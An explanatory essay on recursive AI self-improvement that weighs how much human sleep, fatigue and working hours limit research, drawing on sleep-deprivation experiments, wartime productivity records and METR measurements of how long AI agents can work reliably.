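# Human limits on AI self-improvement: sleep, rare ideas and what changes without them

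## What are the human limits said to hold back AI self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems. For most of the field's history, people did all the work in that loop, from choosing problems and writing code to reading results and deciding what went into the next model. They worked within human limits, since researchers need sleep, tire after some hours of concentration, and may go a whole career without an idea that changes the field. An automated researcher, meaning an AI system that carries out research tasks such as proposing, coding, running and interpreting experiments, doesn't need sleep and can run in many copies at once. Some forecasters conclude that AI progress could change pace abruptly once such systems do most of the research. This conclusion relies on several differences between people and machines, most of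 them unrelated to sleep.

### From Good's machine to a staff that never sleeps

The idea is much older than today's AI systems. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", a line that *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes in a timeline of early arguments. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

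This reasoning depends on skill at design, which Good distinguished from speed, and not on sleep or working hours. In the passages from the paper quoted on organism.earth, he credits machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation and people with imagination. He also thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once, even if its pulse rate were a million times the brain's. He forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. None did, but the argument is conditional, so the missed date does not refute it.

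Its weak point is the step from a machine that can design a better machine to a rapid series of much better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, or if the loop runs short of some other input, such as computing power or data.

One limit cited is the human need for sleep. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, predicted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in February 2026 that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American AI company would grow from the single-digit thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software. Most of these staff, he wrote, "will neither sleep nor eat nor use the bathroom", and their only objective would be to make themselves smarter.

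Ball's argument is mostly about the number of researchers, not the hours they work. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 work on small gains within the current approach and 200 look for new approaches. With automated assistants, the 800 could search far more widely for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute (the computing power spent on training) needed to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency doubles, the same model needs half the compute. Ball takes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, the figure that a laboratory relying on human researchers improves its efficiency about fourfold a year, and then asks how ten times as many researchers would change that. If the gains grew in proportion, the yearly improvement would be fortyfold. Ball thinks this unlikely, because people may already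 have been finding most of what was practical to use, and he offers eightfold and 4.8-fold as more modest possibilities. In the pessimistic case, the automated assistants find only what people would have found anyway, but sooner.

These are illustrations, and no data supports choosing one over another. They differ less than they seem to, because fourfold growth is two doublings a year, eightfold is three, and fortyfold is a little over five. Even fortyfold growth, which Ball considers too good to expect, would make the exponential only about 2.7 times as steep as fourfold growth would.

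He is less definite about the 200. He thinks current models often can't generate interesting hypotheses and research agendas at all, so he pictures a brilliant person with many automated juniors to test the idea. The builders of ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that runs experiments on AI models in a loop, describe a similar division of labour. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* reports that they advertise a "tireless AI researcher". But one of them, Xu Weixian, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that people always supply the initial purpose and the core ideas.

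### Where each limit enters the research cycle

An invented case makes the cycle easier to follow. Suppose a team wants to train a language model on less text.

The team first has to decide whether to work on the training text this quarter, when memory use or running costs might be a better target. This takes research taste, which is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from results. Being awake for an extra hour does little to improve it. Then somebody has to propose an idea, perhaps that the model should see the hardest documents last. This step is limited because good ideas are rare and any one person has read only so much.

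Ordinary working limits affect coding the most. Writing code takes hours of concentration, programmers have to stop each evening, and they work more slowly and make mistakes when they are tired.

Next the team runs the experiment by training a few small models with the documents in different orders. This step uses experimental compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to try out ideas, and the computers already run through the night. Human sleep delays this step only when a run finishes or crashes overnight and nobody looks at it until morning. The team then has to judge whether a gain of one percent is real or noise, and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. Fatigue can spoil this judgement, but people who lack taste will get it wrong even when they are rested.

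Finally, the team includes the change, along with many others, in the training run for the next model. How long the run takes depends mostly on the hardware, while people watch for failures and fix them. The loop is complete once the new model can help with the next round of research.

Some systems already cover most of these steps. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, writes code, runs experiments, analyses the data and writes up the result. It produces a manuscript, but someone still has to decide whether the finding belongs in the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps persist in choosing goals. Anthropic is assessing its own product, so its account calls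 for some caution, but Ball, writing from outside the company, identified the same weakness. Automation is most advanced in the middle of the cycle, where hours and speed matter most, and least advanced at the points that require taste.

How much this matters depends on how often the cycle needs a remarkable idea. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) describes the usual round of work as taking a system that performs well, scaling up some part of it, seeing what breaks, finding the engineering fix and scaling again. Anthropic, which Jack Clark co-founded, also argues that sudden insight seldom moves AI forward.

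### Hours, speed, copies and the quality of ideas

Sleep limits only the hours a person can work. An automated researcher may differ from a person in those hours, and also in its speed, the number of copies that work at once and the quality of its ideas.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a survey of the terms writers have used since Good, quotes Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's threshold for automated AI research. AI meets it when it can replace every human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. A researcher who works eight hours a day would work 24 if they needed no sleep, meals or other rest, which is three times as much. One system thinking at 30 times human speed would do 240 hours of work in eight hours, and 30 such systems would do 7,200. If they ran around the clock, they would do 21,600 hours of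 work a day. Speed and copies together account for a factor of 900 in that total, while working without rest accounts for a factor of three.

Nobody has measured the factors of 30, which are part of a definition, but the arithmetic shows that little of the imagined advantage comes from staying awake. Running software for more hours and running more copies of it also use the same supply of inference compute, the computing power spent on running trained models. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips can run one copy all day or three copies for eight hours each.

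Making a worker faster can shorten projects that adding more workers cannot. If a piece of theoretical work takes a human 90 days, at one step a day, and each step depends on the result of the one before, a single worker at 30 times human speed finishes in three days. Thirty workers at human speed still need 90, because only one of them can work at a time. If the project were instead to check 90 unrelated ideas, the thirty workers would also finish in three days. Most research falls somewhere between these cases, so forecasting progress by multiplying speed by headcount relies on a strong assumption about how the work divides.

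More hours or more copies allow more attempts, which may turn up a good idea sooner, but they don't make the typical idea better. Copies of one model may also think alike. The AI Futures Model, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues that Cunningham quotes, allows for this in its definition of a "superhuman AI researcher". Besides being 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous, the system must have enough diversity of expertise to stand in for top researchers with complementary skills.

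### What "discontinuous" can mean

People who expect an abrupt change may be imagining any of three different things. These are easiest to tell apart if they all start from the same point, such as algorithmic efficiency growing fourfold a year, or doubling every six months.

In the strict sense, a discontinuity is a sudden jump in capability equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if efficiency had been growing fourfold a year, it would jump by a factor of about 1,000 within days, which is five years of progress at that rate, and might then continue growing fourfold a year.

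A rise in the growth rate has a gradual effect. If growth goes from fourfold to eightfold a year, efficiency doesn't jump on the day of the change, but after one year it is twice what it would have been, and after five years 32 times. Ball's scenarios for the 800 are of this kind. He also writes that automation will bring "at least a step-change improvement in AI progress", by which he means a step in the pace of progress rather than a jump in capability.

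In the most dramatic mathematical models, growth reaches a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes straight up. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a single year. No real quantity can do this, so the equation must stop describing the world some time before that date. David Roodman, whose model of world output has this property, said of the growth it projects, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big."

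Growth can also keep speeding up without ever having such a date. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress that keeps getting faster while outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware stay fixed. This is a stronger condition than a single rise in the growth rate, but a weaker one than an asymptote. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a similar distinction for economies. In their "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every moment, while in "Type II" output becomes infinite in finite time. Which course a model takes depends on whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition for research in several connected sectors.

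The popular labels do not match these distinctions. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Good meant only that machines would become far more intelligent than people. The economist William Nordhaus uses "Singularity" for economic growth above 20 percent a year, which involves no infinity.

### The name of the loop, and two measures of capability

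People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates what advanced AI models can do, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compare definitions of the term. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Clark, requires a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, though Clark has elsewhere allowed a "prosaic" version in which AI companies only see their productivity compound. In the technical literature, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found one family of words ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve")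 used for everything from a model that revises its own answers to a system that conducts AI research.

The broad sense of AI self-improvement, in which people may or may not still take part, suits a question about human limits best, because in the narrow sense people no longer take part and their need for sleep cannot slow the process.

Claims that the loop is speeding up need a measure of capability, and two are common. The time horizon, which METR tracks, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. According to Clark, it rose from four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The model may finish much sooner than a person would, and the time horizon does not measure how long it can keep working before its performance declines. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which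 the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for general capability.

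## How much research time do sleep and fatigue cost?

Working hours are the easiest difference between people and automated researchers to quantify. A week has 168 hours, so if a researcher works 45 of them, a machine that never stops works about 3.7 times as long. The ratio is 4.2 for someone who works 40 hours and 2.8 for someone who works 60. Because the length of a week is fixed, so is the multiple, which matters for whether progress speeds up once or keeps speeding up.

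Sleep accounts for the smaller part of the factor of 3.7. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 112 hours a week, so doing without sleep would multiply their waking time by 1.5. The remaining factor of about 2.5 is the ratio of those 112 waking hours to the 45 the researcher works. Meals, family and leisure take up the other 67 hours. People could in principle spend some of that time on research, but whether they would get more done depends on how they tire.

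### Sleeping less

Sleeping less gives a person more hours to work, but controlled experiments show that performance declines within days. In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published a laboratory study of 48 healthy adults. Some spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night for 14 nights, while others went three nights without sleep. In the four-hour and six-hour groups, performance got steadily worse on every task. These volunteers felt sleepier at first, but their sleepiness ratings then barely changed while their scores kept falling, so they were largely unaware of the decline. Lapses of attention rose almost in proportion to the total time a person had spent awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day, which leaves a little over eight hours for sleep.

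The researchers said the impairment from sleeping six hours or less a night was equivalent to that from up to two nights without sleep, but that figure combines two groups. *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, an article by the company soon.works, reports the groups separately. After two weeks, the six-hour group was as impaired as people who had gone one night without sleep. Only the four-hour group reached the level of two sleepless nights, and it did so on two of the tasks.

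A second experiment from the same year was shorter and used older volunteers. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery*, Belenky, Wesensten and colleagues (2003) gave 66 people with commercial driving licences three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week, then eight hours for three nights. Several times a day, the volunteers spent ten minutes pressing a button whenever a light came on. The three-hour group got slower every day and missed more and more signals. The five-hour group slowed for a few days and then seemed to settle at a lower level. Even the seven-hour group, which lost only an hour in bed each night, was slower on the second day of recovery than at the start.

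The two experiments gave different results on whether moderate sleep loss does more harm the longer it lasts. Belenky and colleagues think the brain adapts and holds performance steady at a reduced level, whereas Van Dongen's six-hour group kept getting worse. Belenky's one-week experiment may have been too short to show a slow decline.

Both results rule out cutting sleep as an easy way to gain working time, and the harm lasts beyond the short nights. In *Neurobehavioral Dynamics Following Chronic Sleep Restriction*, Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues (2010) limited volunteers to four hours in bed for five nights, then gave them one recovery night of up to ten hours. Even after ten hours, volunteers were less attentive and more fatigued than normal. A researcher who did the same before a deadline would gain 20 waking hours that week but start the next week impaired.

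Pressing a button when a light comes on is very different from choosing an experiment, so it is less clear how much of this carries over to research. The button task was also the measure most sensitive to lost sleep in the larger study that Belenky and colleagues drew their data from. Tucker, Whitney and colleagues (*Effects of sleep deprivation on dissociated components of executive functioning*, 2010) separated the parts of more complicated tests and found that some executive processes, which direct and control other thinking, stayed intact without sleep. They concluded that, contrary to the usual view, such functions are not especially vulnerable to sleep loss. In an earlier experiment, Tucker et al. (*The Variable Response-Stimulus Interval Effect*, 2009) found that sleep loss damaged the ability to keep paying attention over minutes but not the ability to prepare a response over seconds.

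In research, sleep loss probably does the most harm to dull tasks. Reading through logs for an hour or checking a long program for a mistake takes sustained attention, which is the first thing to fail, and a missed bug can invalidate a week of results. The review *Sleep Deprivation and Vigilant Attention* also reports that tired people get worse faster the longer they stay on one task. The evidence that a short night harms research taste is much weaker.

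People also differ in how vulnerable they are to sleep loss. In *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*, Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004) tested 21 adults and found that this vulnerability behaves like a stable trait. A laboratory may therefore employ a few people who do well on little sleep, but it can't expect this of its whole staff.

### Working more of the waking day

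People who sleep eight hours a night could still work far more than 45 hours a week, and a loss of simple alertness wouldn't obviously prevent it. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules* (2026), well-rested volunteers performed about equally well throughout a 16-hour waking day. But they took tests at intervals, while a job requires effort hour after hour.

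Evidence on that comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. The economist John Pencavel's *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2014) uses 1916 records on four groups of workers at a large factory in the Midlands. The largest group was about 100 women who turned fuze bodies on machines, and the others were women, men and boys on lighter or heavier tasks. The records contain 122 weekly observations, with working weeks from 24 to 72.5 hours. Most workers earned piece rates, so the factory had good reason to count their output.

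Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and at about 63 hours an extra hour added nothing. Workers made roughly as much in 56 hours as in 70. Losing the weekly day of rest also reduced output by about a tenth, so six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

The curve gives a rough ceiling on how much a person can do in a week. If the value of an hour falls steadily from full at 49 hours to nothing at 63, the last 14 hours are worth seven fully productive ones, for a maximum of 56. A researcher who tired like a munitions worker could therefore get about a quarter more done by going from 45 hours to 63. A machine that worked all 168 hours of the week without tiring would still have three times as many productive hours.

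Even the quarter may be hard to keep up. In a later paper on munitions workers, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) argues that a very long week leaves people too little time to recover before the next one, so their later work suffers.

Pencavel himself remarks that economists used to thousands of data points may find the study almost anecdotal. Workers who fell ill dropped out of the records, which makes long hours look less harmful than they were, and wartime feeling may have kept tired people going. The larger difficulty is that nobody can count a scientist's output the way they can count shells. Sustained concentration might wear researchers out well before 49 hours, or they might keep thinking about a problem over dinner, which adds working time that no timesheet records. The general pattern, in which extra hours add less and less and eventually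 nothing, is more likely to apply to research than the exact thresholds, which are probably specific to munitions work.

### Does sleep do some of the work?

So far the calculation has treated sleep as lost time, but scientists have often claimed that it helps their work. Otto Loewi, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical signals between nerves, said he woke up with the idea for the experiment that confirmed his theory. Stories like this are poor evidence, because nobody records the nights when a scientist wakes up without an idea.

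Ullrich Wagner and colleagues tested the idea in *Sleep inspires insight* (2004). Their volunteers worked through strings of eight digits, each a 1, a 4 or a 9. They started by comparing the first two digits. If the two were the same, the result was that digit, and if they differed, it was the third digit. The volunteers then compared each result with the next digit in the string, and the seventh result was the answer. They didn't know that the last three results always mirrored the three before them, so the second result was already the answer. Anyone who noticed could stop there, which cut the time for a string from almost nine seconds to a little over two.

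After some practice, the volunteers spent eight hours asleep at night, awake at night or awake during the day. Afterwards, 13 of the 22 who had slept discovered the shortcut, compared with five of 22 in each group that had stayed awake. Rest alone doesn't explain this well, since those who had been awake during the day reported no more tiredness than those who had slept. Among people who slept before they first saw the task, five of 20 found the shortcut, about the same proportion as among those who stayed awake, so sleep seemed to help only when people already had the task in memory.

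Later experiments have given less clear results. Célia Lacaux and colleagues repeated the puzzle experiment in 2021 with a short daytime nap. *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments* (Löwe, Petzka and colleagues, 2025) reports that 83 percent of those who reached only the lightest stage of sleep, called N1, found the rule, against 30 percent of those who stayed awake and 14 percent of those who went on to the deeper stage N2. These numbers suggest that a nap helps most when the person wakes before reaching N2.

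Löwe and colleagues then ran their own preregistered version with 90 people and found the reverse. Their volunteers sorted clouds of moving dots by direction. Partway through, without the volunteers being told, the colour of the dots began to give the answer too. N2 sleep during a 20-minute nap raised the chance that they would notice this, but N1 sleep did not. The final analysis covered 68 people, because the others had failed to learn the basic task, had spotted the rule before the nap or had unusable brain recordings. The different task may explain why the result conflicts with Lacaux's, but Löwe and colleagues also cite three earlier studies in which sleep brought no benefit, or no more than resting awake did.

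Sleep plausibly sometimes helps people notice a pattern in something they have just practised. Researchers don't agree on which stage of sleep is responsible, and a pattern that volunteers can find within an hour is much easier to discover than a new way of training AI models. If the effect extends to research, some of a scientist's 56 hours of weekly sleep are productive and the advantage of a sleepless machine is smaller than 3.7, though we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

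Whether an AI loses anything by not sleeping depends on what sleep does. Sleep may undo a side effect of being awake. Connections throughout the brain appear to weaken during sleep, and Löwe and colleagues compare this to regularisation, a machine learning technique that shrinks a network's weights (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned) towards zero so that it doesn't memorise accidental details. They speculate that a similar process during sleep makes insight easier for people. Engineers already apply regularisation during training, and an ordinary language model's weights then stay fixed while it is in use, so its work causes no build-up that sleep would need to clear.

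The other possibility, which fits Wagner's results better, is that sleep reorganises what a person learned during the day. A machine could lack this benefit, since a model with fixed weights doesn't rework its knowledge overnight. To get the equivalent, its developers have to retrain it or have it go back over its own notes. This uses computing power, but unlike sleep, it doesn't have to interrupt the research, because one copy can do the reviewing while another carries on. The benefit of sleep is therefore a reason to build such a step into automated research.

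### Shifts, time zones and computers that run at night

A laboratory can keep a project going around the clock with human researchers by hiring about four people for every post and putting them on shifts, or by opening three offices eight hours apart, each handing over to the next at the end of its working day. The three offices would cover 120 hours from Monday to Friday without anyone working at night. A machine working all 168 hours of the week would have only 1.4 times as many.

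Night work isn't always less productive, either. Pencavel also examined records on women who cut shell forgings in 12-hour shifts, alternating weekly between days and nights. The night workers produced at least as much as the day workers, and in one set of hourly records about nine percent more, after allowing for staff numbers and newer machinery. But the wartime committee that commissioned the research judged the results of permanent night work very unfavourable, because workers couldn't get proper sleep during the day.

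Unfinished thinking is harder to hand over at a shift change. A fresh worker can take over a lathe in a minute because each piece is like the last, but a researcher who takes over an investigation has to learn what the last person tried, what they suspected and which odd result they had decided to ignore. Shifts therefore recover nearly all of the lost time in jobs such as watching a training run for failures, but much less where the work depends on one person's understanding.

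Computers run through the night, so a researcher who wants to compare 40 settings can queue all 40 runs on Friday evening and find the results on Monday. As long as no run depends on the outcome of another, the researcher's weekend off doesn't delay the experiment.

### Waiting for someone to read the result

When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the next run can't start until somebody has read that result. For example, suppose reading a result and setting up the next run take no time. Suppose also that a person can start runs only from 09:00 to 19:00 on weekdays, while an automated researcher can start them at any time.

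With one-hour runs, the person starts ten a day, or 50 a week, and the machine starts 168 a week. With six-hour runs, the person starts one at 09:00 and another at 15:00, which finishes at 21:00, after the person has left. The person therefore starts 10 a week and the machine starts 28.

| Length of each run | Person's starts per week | Machine's starts per week | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
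| 1 hour | 50 | 168 | 3.4 times |
| 6 hours | 10 | 28 | 2.8 times |
| 8 hours | 10 | 21 | 2.1 times |
| 10 hours | 5 | 16.8 | 3.4 times |
| 24 hours | 5 | 7 | 1.4 times |

The advantage shrinks as experiments lengthen, though not smoothly. Eight-hour runs suit a person well because the second can run from 17:00 to 01:00, filling six of the 14 hours when the person is away. Ten-hour runs are less convenient because each one ends just as the researcher leaves, and staying five minutes late to start another would double the number of runs completed that week. People who work with such schedules tend to learn this quickly and plan around it, which the example doesn't account for. They can also write a simple script, which needs no intelligence, to start the next run automatically whenever the choice follows a fixed rule.

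Nights and weekends add little delay to very long runs. A two-week run takes 336 hours. The longest wait after it finishes is 62 hours, from just after 19:00 on Friday to 09:00 on Monday, or a little under a fifth of the run time. If the run is equally likely to finish at any hour of the week, the average wait is about 14 hours, or four percent. A crash is more serious because the hardware may sit idle all weekend, but a laboratory can deal with that by keeping an engineer on call.

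Constant attention therefore helps most in a long series of short experiments where each result decides the next step. But the machine's 168 one-hour runs use more than three times as much experimental compute as the person's 50, so only a laboratory with enough chips can get the full gain.

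## Can AI research agents work without tiring?

A machine that never stops gets the full advantage over someone working a 45-hour week only if its last hour is as useful as its first. A model with fixed weights answers the same question equally well at any hour. But an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, rarely gets the same input twice. Before each action, it reads a growing record of its instructions, the commands it has run, their output and its own remarks. This record, called the context, is its working memory, and it can get worse as the job goes on.

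### What takes the place of fatigue

Suppose the invented team that wants to train a model on less text leaves the whole project to an agent. In the first hour, the agent writes a script that sorts the documents by difficulty and accidentally drops a tenth of them. Nothing crashes, but every later experiment compares the wrong things, and the agent draws sensible conclusions from bad numbers. A rested person can make the same mistake. The agent is as skilled in the tenth hour as in the first, but by then it has built nine hours of work on the error.

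A long record causes a separate problem. After 20 experiments, the context may hold hundreds of pages of output, and the model may overlook an early instruction or a warning that appeared only once. The context also has a maximum size, so the software eventually has to cut something. If the job continues in a new session, the agent starts with only what the last session saved. It may then spend an afternoon retrying an approach it had already found useless.

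Older models repeated failed actions even within one session. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read the transcripts of 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the same action. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to find information themselves, and both are common in research.

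Very simple tasks make it easier to isolate the effect of a task's length. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the facts they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step still fell as the number of steps grew, partly because the context got longer and partly because models made more mistakes when the record already contained mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to it.

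Wanda Hou and colleagues (2025) had models repeat a single operation many times, such as replacing letters according to a rule. Beyond a certain number of repetitions, the success rate fell far more steeply than the exponential decline expected if each repetition carried the same independent risk of error. Both experiments show that a model can get worse during a task even when the steps don't get harder. Neither gives a rate of decline for research, because a research agent would write a short program for such a task.

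### Notes, summaries and fresh starts

Engineers counter these problems by controlling what the model reads. When the context is nearly full, the model can write a summary and continue from it. It can also keep notes in a file that outlasts the session. Alternatively, the software can start a fresh copy of the model with the original instructions and any saved notes.

A summary saves space by leaving things out, but nobody knows when it is written which odd result will matter later. Researchers who take over an investigation at a shift change have the same difficulty. Notes last longer, but they can preserve an error. If they wrongly state that a sorting script works, every later session starts from a false premise. Restarting without notes removes the false premise but also loses the list of dead ends. Keeping raw results separate from conclusions in the notes helps, because a new copy of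 the agent can then check the conclusions against the results.

Restarting a model is also much quicker than human recovery. A fresh copy has its full abilities immediately, while people who are short of sleep need more than one long night to recover fully.

But a restart helps only if a person or a test detects that the work has gone wrong. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing a job that would take a person 16 hours, and the risk of failure is the same in every hour. If nobody checks until the end, it needs two attempts on average, or 32 hours' worth of work. If the job is divided into four parts with a reliable test after each, the agent completes a part 84 percent of the time and repeats only the parts that fail, so the total averages about 19 hours. Without the tests, dividing the job gains nothing, because the chance of completing all four parts in a row is still 50 percent.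 This method works well for programs that either pass or fail their tests, but not for a one percent gain that might be noise, which a person usually has to judge.

### A half-life for AI agents

The assumption that every hour carries equal risk comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who applied it to METR's time horizons. Those horizons count hours of human work, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A long run therefore doesn't show that an agent has a long time horizon. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recalls Anthropic's claim in late 2025 that Claude had worked unaided for more than 30 hours on a chat application. Those hours measure how long the software ran, and a skilled team might have needed more or less time to do the same work.

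Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/T. It succeeds on a quarter of tasks twice as long as T and an eighth of those three times as long. We would expect this pattern if a task were a chain of steps and failure at any step ruined the whole task, with little chance of repair. The curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

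The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon should be 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, the ratio of the logarithms of 0.8 and 0.5. METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, so its 80 percent horizon should be at least about 5.2 hours. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes. The writer Ramez Naam gives four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which is also well below the prediction.

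A result from one model proves little, because measurements of horizons this long are very noisy. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from five hours to 66. But the shortfall isn't unique to Mythos Preview. Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, whereas a constant failure rate implies they would be about three times shorter.

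Ord has since changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the curve. The chance of success becomes 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^k. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is less than 1, the rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated that k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table applies these values to a worker with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours.

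| Failure rate | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 84% | 50% | 6% |
| Typical agent (k = 0.6) | 74% | 50% | 20% |
| People (k = 0.37) | 66% | 50% | 31% |

At the same horizon, then, people would fail more often than AI agents on short tasks and less often on very long ones. Ord had earlier suggested that people might be better at repairing mistakes. He also suggested that the curve might flatten because it combines results from people of different ability. The more able people account for most of the successes on long tasks, so the combined curve flattens even if each person fails at a constant rate.

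The same objection applies to agents, because tasks differ too. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its success therefore depended on which task it got. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't show that the failure rate falls within a task, however precisely METR measures them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant or even rising failure rate, can produce the same curve.

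Zhao gets around this by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task of the same kind, since both require two hours of work without failing. The single long success is more likely if the rate falls as the agent works, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and less likely if the rate rises.

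In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this test showed a falling rate. Using runs launched at different times, he found signs of a rising rate for the five strongest models in METR's older release, and for three of the five strong models he could test this way in the newer one. When he used all pairs of runs but kept only tasks for which METR had timed people, he found no such signs for any of ten models. The test also assumes that a long task is like a short one carried on for longer. If long tasks are harder for agents than the time people take on them suggests, the results would look the same as if the agents were getting worse.

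The time a task takes people seems to be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI systems. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while beyond that difficulty rose steadily with length. Stopping agents at several points in the same task would therefore be a better way to test whether they decline during it than comparing different tasks.

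The uncertainty matters most when a job has to be right nearly every time. If an agent succeeds on half of 16-hour tasks, a constant failure rate implies 99 percent success on tasks of about 14 minutes, while k = 0.6 implies it only on tasks of about 50 seconds. Nobody has enough data to choose between the two models.

### What a longer budget buys

An agent can fail less often on short tasks and still gain little from extra time. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine learning engineering. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The models tested are long obsolete.

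METR has since compared people and agents by money instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

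METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further one percent of speed. It then ran six models on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 for each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 achieved about one percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, whereas $10,000 of human work would buy about four percent at METR's estimated rate. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. The human figure is uncertain because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's estimates, and newer models might do better. Still, the results resemble those in RE-Bench, where agents did better than people on a small budget but worse on a large one.

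An experiment at Anthropic had the opposite result. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and the score measured how much the supervisor closed the gap between its own performance and the strong model's best. Anthropic reports that two researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The 800 hours are the combined total for agents that worked in parallel and shared their findings, so the experiment doesn't show that a single agent can keep going for a month. If each researcher worked 40 hours, the agents had ten times as many hours as the two researchers combined. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

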